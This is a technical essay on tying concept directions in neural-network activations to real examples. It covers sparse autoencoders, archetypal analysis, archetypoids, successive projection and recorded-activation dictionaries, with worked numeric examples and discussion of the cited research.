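# Grounding concept directions in real examples with archetypes and prototypes

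## What it means to tie a concept direction to real examples

Concept-based interpretability studies neural networks through directions in their internal activity, each standing for something a person could name, such as fur, a date or the lower edge of an object. Researchers usually learn these directions by fitting them to recordings of that activity, but the standard fitting rules do not require a direction to resemble anything the network has processed. Archetype and prototype methods add that requirement. Some build each direction as a weighted average of recorded data points. Others use individual data points as directions, or have a classifier compare each new input with stored examples.

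When a network processes an input, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations, one for each image patch in many vision models and one for each word piece in a language model. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Each neuron is one coordinate axis of this space, while a concept direction can be any arrow in it and combine any number of coordinates.

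### Why a direction and not a neuron

Early work looked for concepts in single neurons, but found that some neurons respond to unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed an explanation that much of the field adopted, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting those directions be only nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature, so some neurons must respond to several. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding,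 and learned directions from the activations instead.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation can produce mixed neurons without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the layer has room for both. So the case for directions doesn't depend on superposition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary-learning methods can recover interpretable features without superposition.

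The case against neurons has weakened lately. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which ran a similar test on 23 open models. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per word piece but a larger number of them. The largest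 Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. These results all concern the hidden units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks. The methods described here work on any collection of activation vectors, so they would still apply whichever side is right, though they would be less needed if single neurons turned out to be good enough.

### Dictionary learning

Most ways of finding concept directions solve one problem under different rules, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $A$. Then look for a dictionary $D$ and codes $Z$. The $m$ rows of $D$ are the atoms, each a vector of $d$ numbers that represents one concept. Row $i$ of $Z$ holds the $m$ weights with which the atoms combine to rebuild activation $i$. The fit minimizes

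$$\|A - ZD\|_F^2,$$

which is the squared difference between each entry of $A$ and its rebuilt value, summed over all entries. An image patch of wet fur might come out as 0.8 times a fur atom plus 0.3 times a water atom.

By itself this formula settles very little. For any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $M$, the codes $ZM$ and the dictionary $M^{-1}D$ rebuild $A$ exactly as well as $Z$ and $D$ do, with different atoms. The constraints do the choosing, and they are what separates these four methods:

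| Method | Constraint on the codes $Z$ | Constraint on the dictionary $D$ | Where an atom can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none | at the average of its cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | atoms of length one, mutually perpendicular | along directions of high variance, whether or not data lie there |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries | anywhere without negative coordinates, including outside the data |
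| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of a small network, few non-zero entries per row | none, apart from a customary fixed length | anywhere |

NMF works only on activations without negative entries, and k-means assigns each activation just one concept. SAEs have neither limit. They can also handle hundreds of millions of activations, because they train in batches with the same tools as the networks being studied. Fel and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than the older methods at equal sparsity.

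An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is typically a single layer that turns an activation $a$ into codes $z = \sigma(aW + b)$, where $W$ has one column per atom, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function that leaves no code negative. The decoder multiplies the codes by $D$, so its weight matrix is the dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ together. Each concept therefore has two separate vectors, a column of $W$ that detects it and a row of $D$ that adds it to the reconstruction.

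An SAE needs a constraint to keep its codes sparse. It usually has more atoms than the activation has dimensions (five times as many in most of the experiments by Fel and colleagues), so infinitely many sets of codes can rebuild the same activation, and a set with thousands of non-zero values would explain nothing to a reader. An older method penalizes the size of the codes. The TopK SAE instead limits their number directly by keeping the $k$ largest codes for each activation and setting the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, codes of 0.9, 0.1, 2.3 and 0.4 become 0.9, 0, 2.3 and 0.

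### Hulls, archetypes and other landmarks

Whether an atom is tied to data depends on where it lies relative to the data, which can be described using the convex hull and the conic hull. If the activations were pins in a board, the convex hull would be the region inside a rubber band stretched tightly around them. It is the set of all weighted averages of the activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The conic hull would be the wedge between the outermost rays drawn from the origin through the pins. Its weights are also non-negative, but they can sum to anything.

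The convex hull of three pins at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) is a triangle. It contains (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway between the first two pins. The point (10, 10) is far outside the triangle but inside the wedge the pins span from the origin, because it is (3, 3) scaled up. The point (1, 0) is outside both.

SAE codes are non-negative, so if the atoms lie in the convex hull of the data, everything the SAE reconstructs (leaving aside any constant offset) lies in the conic hull. How much this excludes depends on where the origin is. In the three-pin example, the conic hull is a narrow wedge. Fel and colleagues, however, standardized their data, which puts the origin at the data's average. The origin then sits inside the rubber band, and the wedge widens to fill the board. The convex hull now contains at least a short arrow in every direction in which the data vary, so confining an atom to it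 limits the atom's length but excludes none of those directions.

Several kinds of landmark can serve as atoms. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) fits three archetypes to images of the handwritten digit 9 and gets a narrow upright nine, a narrow sloped one and a wide upright one. Archetypes lie at the edge of the hull, and the other nines are represented as mixtures of them. A centroid, the cluster average that k-means computes, lies in the interior and looks typical. Archetypes and centroids need not match any real image, whereas an exemplar is an actual data point. A prototype is defined by its role rather than its location, as a learned vector to which a classifier compares its inputs, and it is usually tied to a training example.

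Researchers use "archetype" and "prototype" loosely. Fel and colleagues mention "prototypes" as another name for atoms in general. Their archetypal SAE confines atoms to a hull, but those atoms need not be extremes. Alcacer and colleagues observe that the constraint limits where an atom may lie without pushing it outward, and that the hull is built from centroids.

### What is wrong with an unconstrained atom

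One complaint about a learned concept direction, or atom, is that it may point where no data lie. For fixed codes $Z$ and activations $A$, and with no constraint on the atoms' length, the best dictionary $D$ satisfies $Z^\top Z D = Z^\top A$. If the atoms' codes are linearly independent across the data, each atom is a weighted sum of activations, and some weights may be negative. An atom can therefore amount to "these patches minus those", which need not be close to any real activation. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, Fel and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's atom and the closest real activation averaged about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They warn that probing the model with a direction unrelated to the data may engage no meaningful mechanism.

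That figure is weaker evidence against the atoms than it seems, because a correct atom would score about as badly if its concept always appeared with others. For example, if an activation is the sum of four equally strong concepts at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each is exactly 0.5. Subtracting the other concepts is the natural way to isolate one of them, so a rule against negative weights makes such a concept harder to isolate.

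The other complaint is that a rerun may find different atoms. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post on the same work, describe an SAE trained on Monday and retrained on Tuesday, with almost half of its concepts replaced. Much of the work of labelling the first run's atoms is then lost. Confining atoms to the data might narrow the choice between equally good dictionaries, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs largely to runs that start from the same dictionary. The instability may also matter less than it seems, since the unstable atoms in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tend to fall in the same lower-dimensional subspaces from run to run.

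### Three things "grounded" can mean

An atom can be grounded in the sense that it lies in the convex hull of the data, which means it is a weighted average of data points. It may still not resemble any of them. For example, the midpoint between a cat patch and a car patch is in the hull but may resemble neither, and the average of the entire dataset is in the hull too.

A concept direction can also be tied to real examples by lying near one of them. An exemplar is itself a real example, so its distance is zero. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee nearness, since the midpoint between cat and car is in the hull but may be far from every data point. A direction can also be very close to a data point and still fall outside the hull, if it lies slightly beyond an outermost point.

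The weakest way to tie a concept direction to real examples is to pick the examples after training the dictionary. Someone collects the inputs on which an atom is most active and presents them as its meaning. Interpretability work routinely relies on such top-activating examples, and they can be informative, but they don't constrain the atom. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) defines the top-activating sentence for a direction as the one in the dataset whose activation has the largest dot product with that direction. A finite dataset always has a largest dot product, so every direction, even a random one, has top-activating examples.

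The top-scoring example may also point in a very different direction from the concept. For the direction (0, 1), the activation (10, 3) scores 3 and (0, 2) scores only 2, even though (0, 2) points exactly along the direction and (10, 3) has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with it. SAEs add another mismatch, because people rank inputs by their codes, which depend on the encoder's column, whereas the atom is the decoder's row.

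Even a meaningless direction can have top examples that look coherent. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this with BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and in 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. These are small samples from a single model, but they show no sign that neurons did better than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly attribute the result to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along almost any direction include a cluster of related ones.

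The cluster that a neuron's top examples form depends on the dataset. For one BERT neuron, the top examples from the website Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. The same neuron's top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that opened with a date, and those from novels suggested a third pattern.

SAEs show much the same weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which key components stayed frozen at random values, and the frozen ones scored about as well on interpretability. Even when the examples do reflect what an atom responds to, they show only its strongest activations. Shi and colleagues describe an atom for the language model Gemma-2-2B that tracks words beginning with S fairly accurately but doesn't activate on "short", where a more specific atom activates instead. Someone looking only at the first atom's strongest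 examples would not see this gap.

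## Fitting archetypal analysis

The archetypal SAE takes its constraint from a much older statistical method, which Cutler and Breiman devised in *Archetypal Analysis* (1994) for a problem in air-pollution research. Computer models of how ozone forms in the lower atmosphere contained hundreds of chemical equations and took about a day to simulate one day. A typical project could therefore cover only a few days, and researchers had to choose them well. Cutler and Breiman looked for a handful of extreme days such that every other day was roughly a blend of them.

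They tried this on a smaller scale with 330 days of measurements from the Los Angeles Basin in 1976, using nine variables such as ozone, temperature and wind speed. One of their three archetypes was a typical hot summer day, with ozone at the 92nd percentile and poor visibility, and the real summer days clustered near it. A day's blend of archetypes predicted its ozone level well ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), but predicted wind speed (0.45) and visibility (0.37) much less well.

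A version of PCA run on six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers produced some patterns with a negative distance between two points on the head, so PCA would not have given usable examples. A weighted average of real heads can't contain a negative distance.

### The model and the algorithm

Let $X$ hold the data, with one row for each of $n$ points and $d$ numbers in each row. Archetypal analysis with $K$ archetypes approximates it as

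$$X \approx SCX.$$

$C$ has one row per archetype and $S$ has one row per data point. Both matrices are row-stochastic, meaning their entries are nonnegative and each row sums to one. Each row of $CX$ is an archetype, a weighted average of data points. Each row of $S$ gives the weights for approximating one data point as a blend of archetypes. In dictionary learning terms, $X$ contains the activations, $CX$ is the dictionary and $S$ contains the codes. Unlike an SAE's codes, these must sum to one, so reconstructions stay inside the archetypes' convex hull and can't reach the rest of their conic hull.

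The fit minimizes the residual sum of squares,

$$\mathrm{RSS} = \|X - SCX\|_F^2.$$

Geometrically, this adds up the squared distance from each data point to the nearest point in the archetypes' hull. Minimizing over $S$ and $C$ together is a non-convex problem, which may have many local minima. With either matrix fixed, it is convex, so Cutler and Breiman's algorithm alternates between them:

1. Choose $K$ data points as the starting archetypes.
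2. Hold the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the nearest point in the archetypes' hull, and store its weights as a row of $S$.
3. Hold $S$ fixed and move one archetype at a time. For archetype $k$, subtract from each data point $x_i$ what the other archetypes contribute, which leaves $r_i$. Without constraints, the best position would be $\sum_i s_{ik} r_i / \sum_i s_{ik}^2$. Move the archetype to the point in the data's hull nearest to that position, and store its weights as a row of $C$.
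4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass barely lowers the RSS.

Cutler and Breiman keep the weights summing to one by appending the same large constant to every vector, so that weights with any other sum produce a large error. An ordinary non-negative least-squares solver can then handle both steps.

### Five points

Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and fit three archetypes. The data's hull is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and archetypes at those corners give an RSS of zero. The point (1, 1) then has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, because

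$$0.5\,(0,0) + 0.25\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (1,1).$$

The point (2, 1) has weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

Suppose the algorithm starts from a worse set of archetypes, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), and only the one at (2, 1) can move, to keep the arithmetic short. The data point (0, 4) is far outside this triangle. The nearest point in the triangle is (1.6, 0.8), with weights of 0.2 on (0, 0) and 0.8 on (2, 1). The RSS is 13. Step 3 moves the archetype from (2, 1) to (1.3, 2.4), which lowers the RSS to 8.1, and recomputing the weights lowers it to 4.25. All of the remaining error comes from (0, 4), so further iterations move the archetype closer to that point until the two coincide.

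With fewer archetypes, the solution is not a subset of those corners. The best single archetype is (1.4, 1.2), with an RSS of 22. The best two are (3, 0) and (0, 3), with an RSS of 7, and neither is a data point. For instance, (3, 0) is 0.75 times (4, 0) plus 0.25 times (0, 0). Cutler and Breiman warn that existing archetypes can change as more are added, so a label given to an archetype in one fit may not apply in a fit with more archetypes.

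### What the theorems guarantee

Cutler and Breiman prove that the best single archetype is the mean of the data. If $K$ is more than one but less than the number of data points on the hull's boundary, at least one best solution has all its archetypes on the boundary. To prove this, they move any archetype inside the hull directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The archetypes' new hull contains the old one, so no data point gets farther from it. With enough archetypes to occupy every corner of the data's hull, the RSS is zero.

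The boundary theorem guarantees only that some best solution has all its archetypes on the boundary of the convex hull. Osting, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of archetypal analysis*, construct a dataset for which several triangles are equally good solutions, and one of them has a corner inside the hull. The theorem is often overstated. For example, Alcacer and colleagues, and Bauckhage (2014) in *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls*, write that archetypes always lie on the boundary.

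Shifting all the data by the same amount, or multiplying it all by the same number, leaves the best weights in $S$ and $C$ unchanged. Since each row sums to one, the archetypes and reconstructions shift along with the data. The position of the origin therefore doesn't matter, although it matters a great deal for an SAE. The result does not hold for every affine transformation, although Alcacer and colleagues state that it does. Stretching a single coordinate makes errors in that coordinate count for more, which can move the archetypes, so standardizing each variable separately is a modelling choice. Cutler and Breiman did it for the soldiers' heads and the air pollution but not for a third dataset of temperature profiles from a fusion reactor.

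Archetypal analysis also has a uniqueness theorem, which Alcacer and colleagues state with two conditions. The condition on $C$ is that each archetype draws on at least one data point that no other archetype uses. The condition on $S$ is that each archetype alone represents at least one data point, with a weight of one. If both hold, the only way to remix the archetypes and keep the same reconstruction with valid weights is to reorder them. The five-point solution meets both conditions, because each corner of the triangle forms one archetype by itself and is represented only by that archetype.

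*Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning* (Mørup and Hansen, 2010) states the theorem with only the condition on $C$, which is not enough. If we add a fourth archetype at (1, 1) to the five-point example but still describe every data point with the three corners, each archetype still has a data point of its own in $C$. But no data point is described with the fourth archetype, so it can move anywhere in the triangle without changing the fit.

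Even with both conditions, the theorem only compares solutions that reconstruct the data identically. Solutions that reconstruct the data differently may still have the same error. For example, Osting and colleagues show that for data spread evenly over a disk, the best archetypes are the corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the disk, so any rotation of the polygon is just as good.

More data helps only under some conditions. Osting and colleagues prove that if the data come from a bounded region and the limiting problem has a single best solution, the archetypes converge to that solution as the sample grows. For a convex region with data throughout, their bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n / n)^{1/d}$. With 100 million activations of 768 numbers each, that factor is still about 0.98, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at the scale of a neural network. If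 the data are unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the hull grows with the sample and the archetypes keep moving outward. Osting and colleagues fix this by penalizing the distance between archetypes, but too strong a penalty pulls them all towards the mean.

### What one outlier does

Adding the point (10, 10) to the five-point example, while keeping three archetypes, moves one archetype almost exactly to (10, 10), because leaving the original triangle in place would give an RSS of 128. That leaves two archetypes for the three old corners. The best fit places them at about (3.9, 0) and (0, 1.55), for an RSS of 5.6. Although the point (1, 1) hasn't moved, its weights are now about 0.27 on (3.9, 0), 0.73 on (0, 1.55) and zero on the archetype near the outlier.

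The mirror-image solution, with archetypes at about (0, 3.9) and (1.55, 0), has exactly the same error. A run could return either one, depending on where it starts.

A fourth archetype brings the RSS back to zero but makes the codes ambiguous. The point (2, 1) is 0.25 of (0, 0), 0.5 of (4, 0) and 0.25 of (0, 4), as before, but it is also 0.65 of (0, 0), 0.25 of (4, 0) and 0.1 of (10, 10). Alcacer and colleagues warn of this ambiguity when there are more than $d+1$ archetypes in $d$ dimensions, since no point needs more than $d+1$ of them. Archetypal analysis normally uses far fewer archetypes than dimensions, but a fit with as many archetypes as a typical SAE has latents would need an additional rule, such as sparsity, to determine the codes. Without one, a different solver can produce different codes with the same error.

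### Local minima and starting points

The algorithm can stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves but that is not the best one. Cutler and Breiman measured how often this happened by running the algorithm from 500 random starts on each of their three datasets. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a local minimum.

| Dataset | 2 archetypes | 3 archetypes | 4 archetypes | 5 archetypes |
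|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' heads (200 points) | 0% | 27% | 51% | 73% |
| Air pollution (330 points) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Fusion temperature profiles (40 points) | 0% | 37% | 73% | 76% |

The best solution turned up within the first five starts every time, but these are small problems, and the failure rate rises quickly with the number of archetypes. A final RSS that differs between restarts is a sign of this failure. The usual remedy, unchanged in three decades, is to run the fit from several starts and keep the one with the lowest RSS. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026), which builds archetypes from subsets of the data that the analyst chooses, still does this. Restarts with the same RSS can have different archetypes, as the mirror-image solutions do, so it's worth comparing the archetypes as well as the error.

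Cutler and Breiman started from random data points and advised against choosing ones too close together. Mørup and Hansen's FurthestSum method spreads the starting points out. It begins with a random data point and repeatedly adds the one with the largest total distance to those already chosen. It then replaces the random first point using the same rule. In the five-point example, it starts from (1, 1), picks (4, 0) and (0, 4), then replaces (1, 1) with (0, 0), which gives the exact answer before any fitting. Mørup and Hansen prove that each point the method picks is a corner of the hull of the points not yet chosen.

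Mair and Sjölund (2023), in *Archetypal Analysis++*, propose choosing each new starting point at random, with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the hull of the points already chosen. If the method has already picked (4, 0) and (0, 4), it next picks (0, 0) with a probability of 76%, (1, 1) with 19% and (2, 1) with 5%. A point inside the hull cannot be chosen. Mair and Sjölund compared starting methods on 15 real datasets with between 15 and 100 archetypes, running 30 passes of the algorithm from each start. Their method gave the lowest error in almost all cases, while random points and FurthestSum, the two most common choices, often gave the worst starts. FurthestSum also often did worse when each variable had been standardized separately.

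The new method takes longer to initialize because it solves a small optimization problem for every data point each time it adds an archetype. Measuring each point's distance to the nearest chosen point, instead of to the hull, takes much less computation and sometimes works about as well. This shortcut is identical to k-means++, a standard way to initialize k-means.

A bad start can also leave a redundant archetype inside the hull of the others. Its column of $S$ is then zero or can be made zero without raising the error. Cutler and Breiman replace such an archetype with the data point that the current fit reconstructs worst.

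### How many archetypes

The RSS of the best fit never rises when $K$ increases, so the lowest RSS can't be used to pick $K$. The traditional method is to plot RSS against $K$ and look for the point where the curve flattens. The RSS values of 22, 7 and 0 make the choice clear in the five-point example, but curves from real data often flatten gradually. Too few archetypes leave large errors, while too many are harder to interpret and may change from run to run.

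Alcacer and colleagues therefore also check whether repeated runs agree. For a remote-sensing image with 200 wavelengths per pixel, they found that six was the largest number of archetypes that gave reliable solutions. They note that no selection method is universally accepted. More recently, Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026), in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, choose the $K$ that gives the highest likelihood on data kept out of the fit. This recovered the true number of archetypes in their synthetic tests. Their experiments used counts, categories and yes-or-no data, so they don't show whether the method works for continuous activations.

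### Outliers and missing extremes

Eugster and Leisch (2010) warn in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis* that a single outlier can break down the solution. The starting methods don't protect against this because they are designed to favor distant points. If Mair and Sjölund's method starts at (0, 0) in the example with the outlier, it picks (10, 10) next with 84% probability.

An archetype that has settled on an outlier is easy to spot, because its row of $C$ puts nearly all the weight on one data point and few other points give it much weight. In the example, no point other than (10, 10) gives that archetype a weight above about 0.12. A rare but genuine concept could produce the same pattern, so someone has to look at the data point before discarding it. Robust versions of the method reduce the influence of points with large errors, but they may miss an outlier if an archetype reaches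 it early, because the outlier's error is then zero.

The opposite problem, an extreme missing from the dataset, is much harder to detect. Removing (0, 0) from the original five points and refitting three archetypes gives (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), with an RSS of zero. If (0, 0) was a pure type, the fit has replaced it with a mixture, and the RSS does not reveal this. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (Seth and Eugster, 2014) acknowledges that a true archetype may lie outside the hull, but says that finding it would require strong assumptions.

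Some versions let archetypes leave the hull. Alcacer and colleagues describe one where each row of $C$ can sum to slightly more or less than one, which moves an archetype directly away from or towards the origin. The position of the origin therefore matters again. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (2017) instead penalizes distance from the hull, and classical archetypal analysis is the limit as the penalty weight goes to infinity. It also proves that its archetypes are robust to noise, but only if the underlying solution is unique. The strength of that guarantee depends on a constant that is difficult to work out even for simple shapes.

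### Large datasets

The matrix $C$ has a weight for each pair of archetype and data point. For 4,000 archetypes and 100 million activations, that is 400 billion weights, or 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each. Most of these weights are zero in a typical solution, and Wedenborg and colleagues save work by updating only a small set of non-zero weights at a time.

Mørup and Hansen replaced the exact solver with a gradient method that improves all the weights a little at each step. The work per step is proportional to $n \times d \times K$, but the method needs many more steps. A run that hits its step limit too early can look finished, so it is useful to continue the run and check whether the archetypes still move.

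One can also shrink the data first. Only the corners of the hull matter for a perfect fit, so one could discard every other point. This works in two or three dimensions but not in hundreds, because the expected number of corners grows exponentially with the dimension. Bauckhage also shows that the worst-case error bound grows with the number of corners. Other shortcuts are to run PCA first, or to fit a weighted sample that favours points far from the mean. Alcacer and colleagues caution that such shortcuts may introduce errors. The archetypal SAE replaces the data with k-means centroids, which pulls the available hull inward.

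### Variants

Kernel archetypal analysis handles curved structure. The RSS depends on the data only through the inner products between pairs of points, and Mørup and Hansen point out that any other suitable measure of similarity can therefore replace them. The archetypes are then averages in an implicit feature space, and generally no input corresponds to them. Alcacer and colleagues note that restricting archetypes to actual data points, called archetypoids, solves this. The similarity matrix has $n^2$ entries, so large datasets require an approximation.

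Probabilistic versions suit data for which squared error makes little sense, such as yes-or-no survey answers. Averaging these answers doesn't give another set of yes-or-no answers, so Seth and Eugster form the hull from the probabilities behind them. An archetypal respondent is then a list of probabilities. For continuous data with normal noise of equal variance in every direction, their method reduces to the classical one. A package on CRAN, the R language's software archive, fits the classical, kernel and probabilistic versions and includes Mair and Sjölund's starting method.

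Deep versions of archetypal analysis train a neural network to transform the data and fit archetypes in the transformed space. Alcacer and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can move almost any data points to the corners, so the archetypes may reflect the transformation as much as the data. In one study they cite, training on the same molecules with different additional information produced substantially different archetypes. This makes deep versions a poor fit for interpretability, which aims to describe a space that another network has already learned. Fitting ordinary archetypes to recorded activations leaves that space unchanged.

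## Choosing actual examples, or averages of them, as atoms

An archetype is an average of data points, so it may not match any real input. Other factorizations tie atoms to the data more tightly or more loosely. Alcacer and colleagues describe several in the notation of archetypal analysis, $X \approx SCX$, where $C$ builds the atoms from the data and $S$ holds the codes. Each atom is a data point if its row of $C$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a weighted average of data points if the row can hold any non-negative weights that sum to one. Plain NMF and semi-NMF drop $C$ and fit the atoms directly.

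### Atoms that are data points

The strictest method is k-medoids, which allows only zeros and ones in both matrices. Each atom is a data point, called a medoid, and exactly one medoid represents each data point. For the five points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the best three medoids are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). The medoid (1, 1) also represents (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the total squared distance is 3.

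Archetypoid analysis also uses data points as atoms, but it describes the other points as blends of them, with codes that sum to one. Three archetypoids fit the five points perfectly, because the corners of the five points' hull are data points. With two, the best choice is (4, 0) and (0, 4), for an RSS of 10.5. Ordinary archetypes at (3, 0) and (0, 3) give an RSS of 7, so requiring real points raises the error by half. The search is also harder, because the entries of $C$ can no longer change gradually. A common approach starts from the data points nearest to the archetypes and swaps in other points as long as the error falls, but it can stop at a local minimum.

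Simplex volume maximization avoids this search by adding one data point at a time, choosing whichever point most enlarges the simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent) whose corners are the chosen points. A simplex's volume is proportional to its height above its base, so this is the point farthest from the flat surface through the points already chosen. The method doesn't measure how well the chosen points reconstruct the rest of the data, and it tends to pick distant outliers, even isolated ones.

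Column subset selection looks for $K$ data points whose weighted sums come closest to the whole dataset. It puts no constraint on the codes, so they can be negative. The name comes from the convention of storing data points as columns.

### Successive projection, step by step

Separable NMF assumes that the dataset contains a pure example of every concept, so that fitting the dictionary only requires finding those examples. Remote-sensing researchers call this the pure-pixel assumption, and topic-modelling researchers call it the anchor-word assumption. The standard method is the successive projection algorithm, which Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, analyze in detail. It repeats two operations:

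1. Select the longest row of the data matrix.
2. Scale that row to length one, giving $u$, and replace every row $r$ with $r - (r \cdot u)\,u$. This removes everything that points in the selected direction.

In the matrix below, rows 1 to 3 are pure examples. Row 4 is half of row 1 plus half of row 2, and row 5 is a quarter of row 1, a quarter of row 2 and half of row 3.

| Row | Data point | Squared length at the start | After selecting row 1 | After selecting row 2 |
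|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | **16** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 13 | **9** | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 4 | (3, 1.5, 0) | 11.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 1.25, 1) | 6.56 | 2.56 | 1 |

The algorithm first selects row 1. Removing its direction sets every first coordinate to zero, which leaves row 2 as the longest. Removing the direction of what remains of row 2 sets every second coordinate to zero, which leaves row 3 as the longest. Taking the three longest rows at the start would have missed row 3, which is shorter than both mixtures. The algorithm works because the longest point in a convex hull is always a corner. Non-negative least squares then recovers the codes, which are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for row 5.

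The lengths at selection are 4, 3 and 2, and their product, 24, is the volume of the box the three rows span. Successive projection therefore greedily enlarges a volume too, which is why *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013) calls it closely related to successive volume maximization. Barbarino and Gillis note that successive projection also selects the same points as QR factorization with column pivoting, a standard routine in numerical libraries and a common heuristic for column subset selection.

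Reconstruction error alone would not have identified the pure rows, because rows 2, 4 and 5 also rebuild the whole matrix exactly when codes can be negative. For example, row 1 equals 2 × row 4 − row 2.

The method works only if each row's codes sum to at most one, which limits its use on neural networks. If row 5 were twice as strong, it would be (4, 2.5, 2), with a squared length of 26.25. The algorithm would then select it first, even though it mixes all three concepts. Dividing each row by its sum fixes this for non-negative data, but not for activations with negative entries. Rescaling every row to the same length doesn't help either, because all rows then tie for the first selection.

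Successive projection also can't find more atoms than the data have dimensions, since nothing remains to select after that. SAEs usually have several times as many atoms as dimensions. A variant that subtracts the first selected point from every row, instead of projecting, finds one more atom. Another variant, successive nonnegative projection, can find every corner of the hull but is much slower.

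Noise can also make the algorithm less accurate. Suppose noise moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the longest atom divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of atoms. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the selected points are within a constant times $\varepsilon\kappa^2$ of the true atoms, and Barbarino and Gillis prove that this bound can't be improved in general when there are three or more atoms. Similar concepts make $\kappa$ large. For example, if two atoms of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.99, $\kappa$ is at least 10 and $\kappa^2$ at least 100. Using the selected points to rescale the data and then running the algorithm again reduces the factor from $\kappa^2$ to $\kappa$.

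Outliers are a bigger problem. If the matrix had a sixth row, (0, 0, 9), the algorithm would select it first, then rows 1 and 2, so a three-atom dictionary would miss row 3. One remedy is to average several points near each corner, but the atom is then no longer an actual example.

### A dictionary of recorded activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built dictionaries for language models in which every atom is a recorded activation scaled to length one. Their method uses matching pursuit to approximate each new activation with atoms already in the dictionary. Matching pursuit finds the atom whose dot product with the unexplained part of the activation is largest in absolute value, subtracts the component along that atom, and repeats for a fixed number of steps. If the remaining error exceeds a threshold, the method adds the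 activation to the dictionary, so a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

The method's main advantage is that it needs less data and time than training SAEs. It used about 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs tested. Building a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small took about 8 minutes, while training an SAE took two to eight hours. This made it practical to build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

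Leask and colleagues tested ITDA's reconstructions by substituting them for a model's activations and measuring how much the model's predictions got worse. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than the original type of SAE but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than SAEs. They don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement for SAEs where good ones already exist.

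Each atom is labeled with the text and the word piece that produced it. In a dictionary of 17,939 atoms for Llama 3.1 70B, one atom came from the word "surprising" and responded to expressions of surprise. Another came from the word "a" in a text about helping students with homework, and the inputs that activated it most were also about that. The label alone doesn't show whether the word or its context matters. An exemplar is tied as closely as possible to a real input, but it includes everything the network represented at that point, so someone still has to work out which part the atom stands for.

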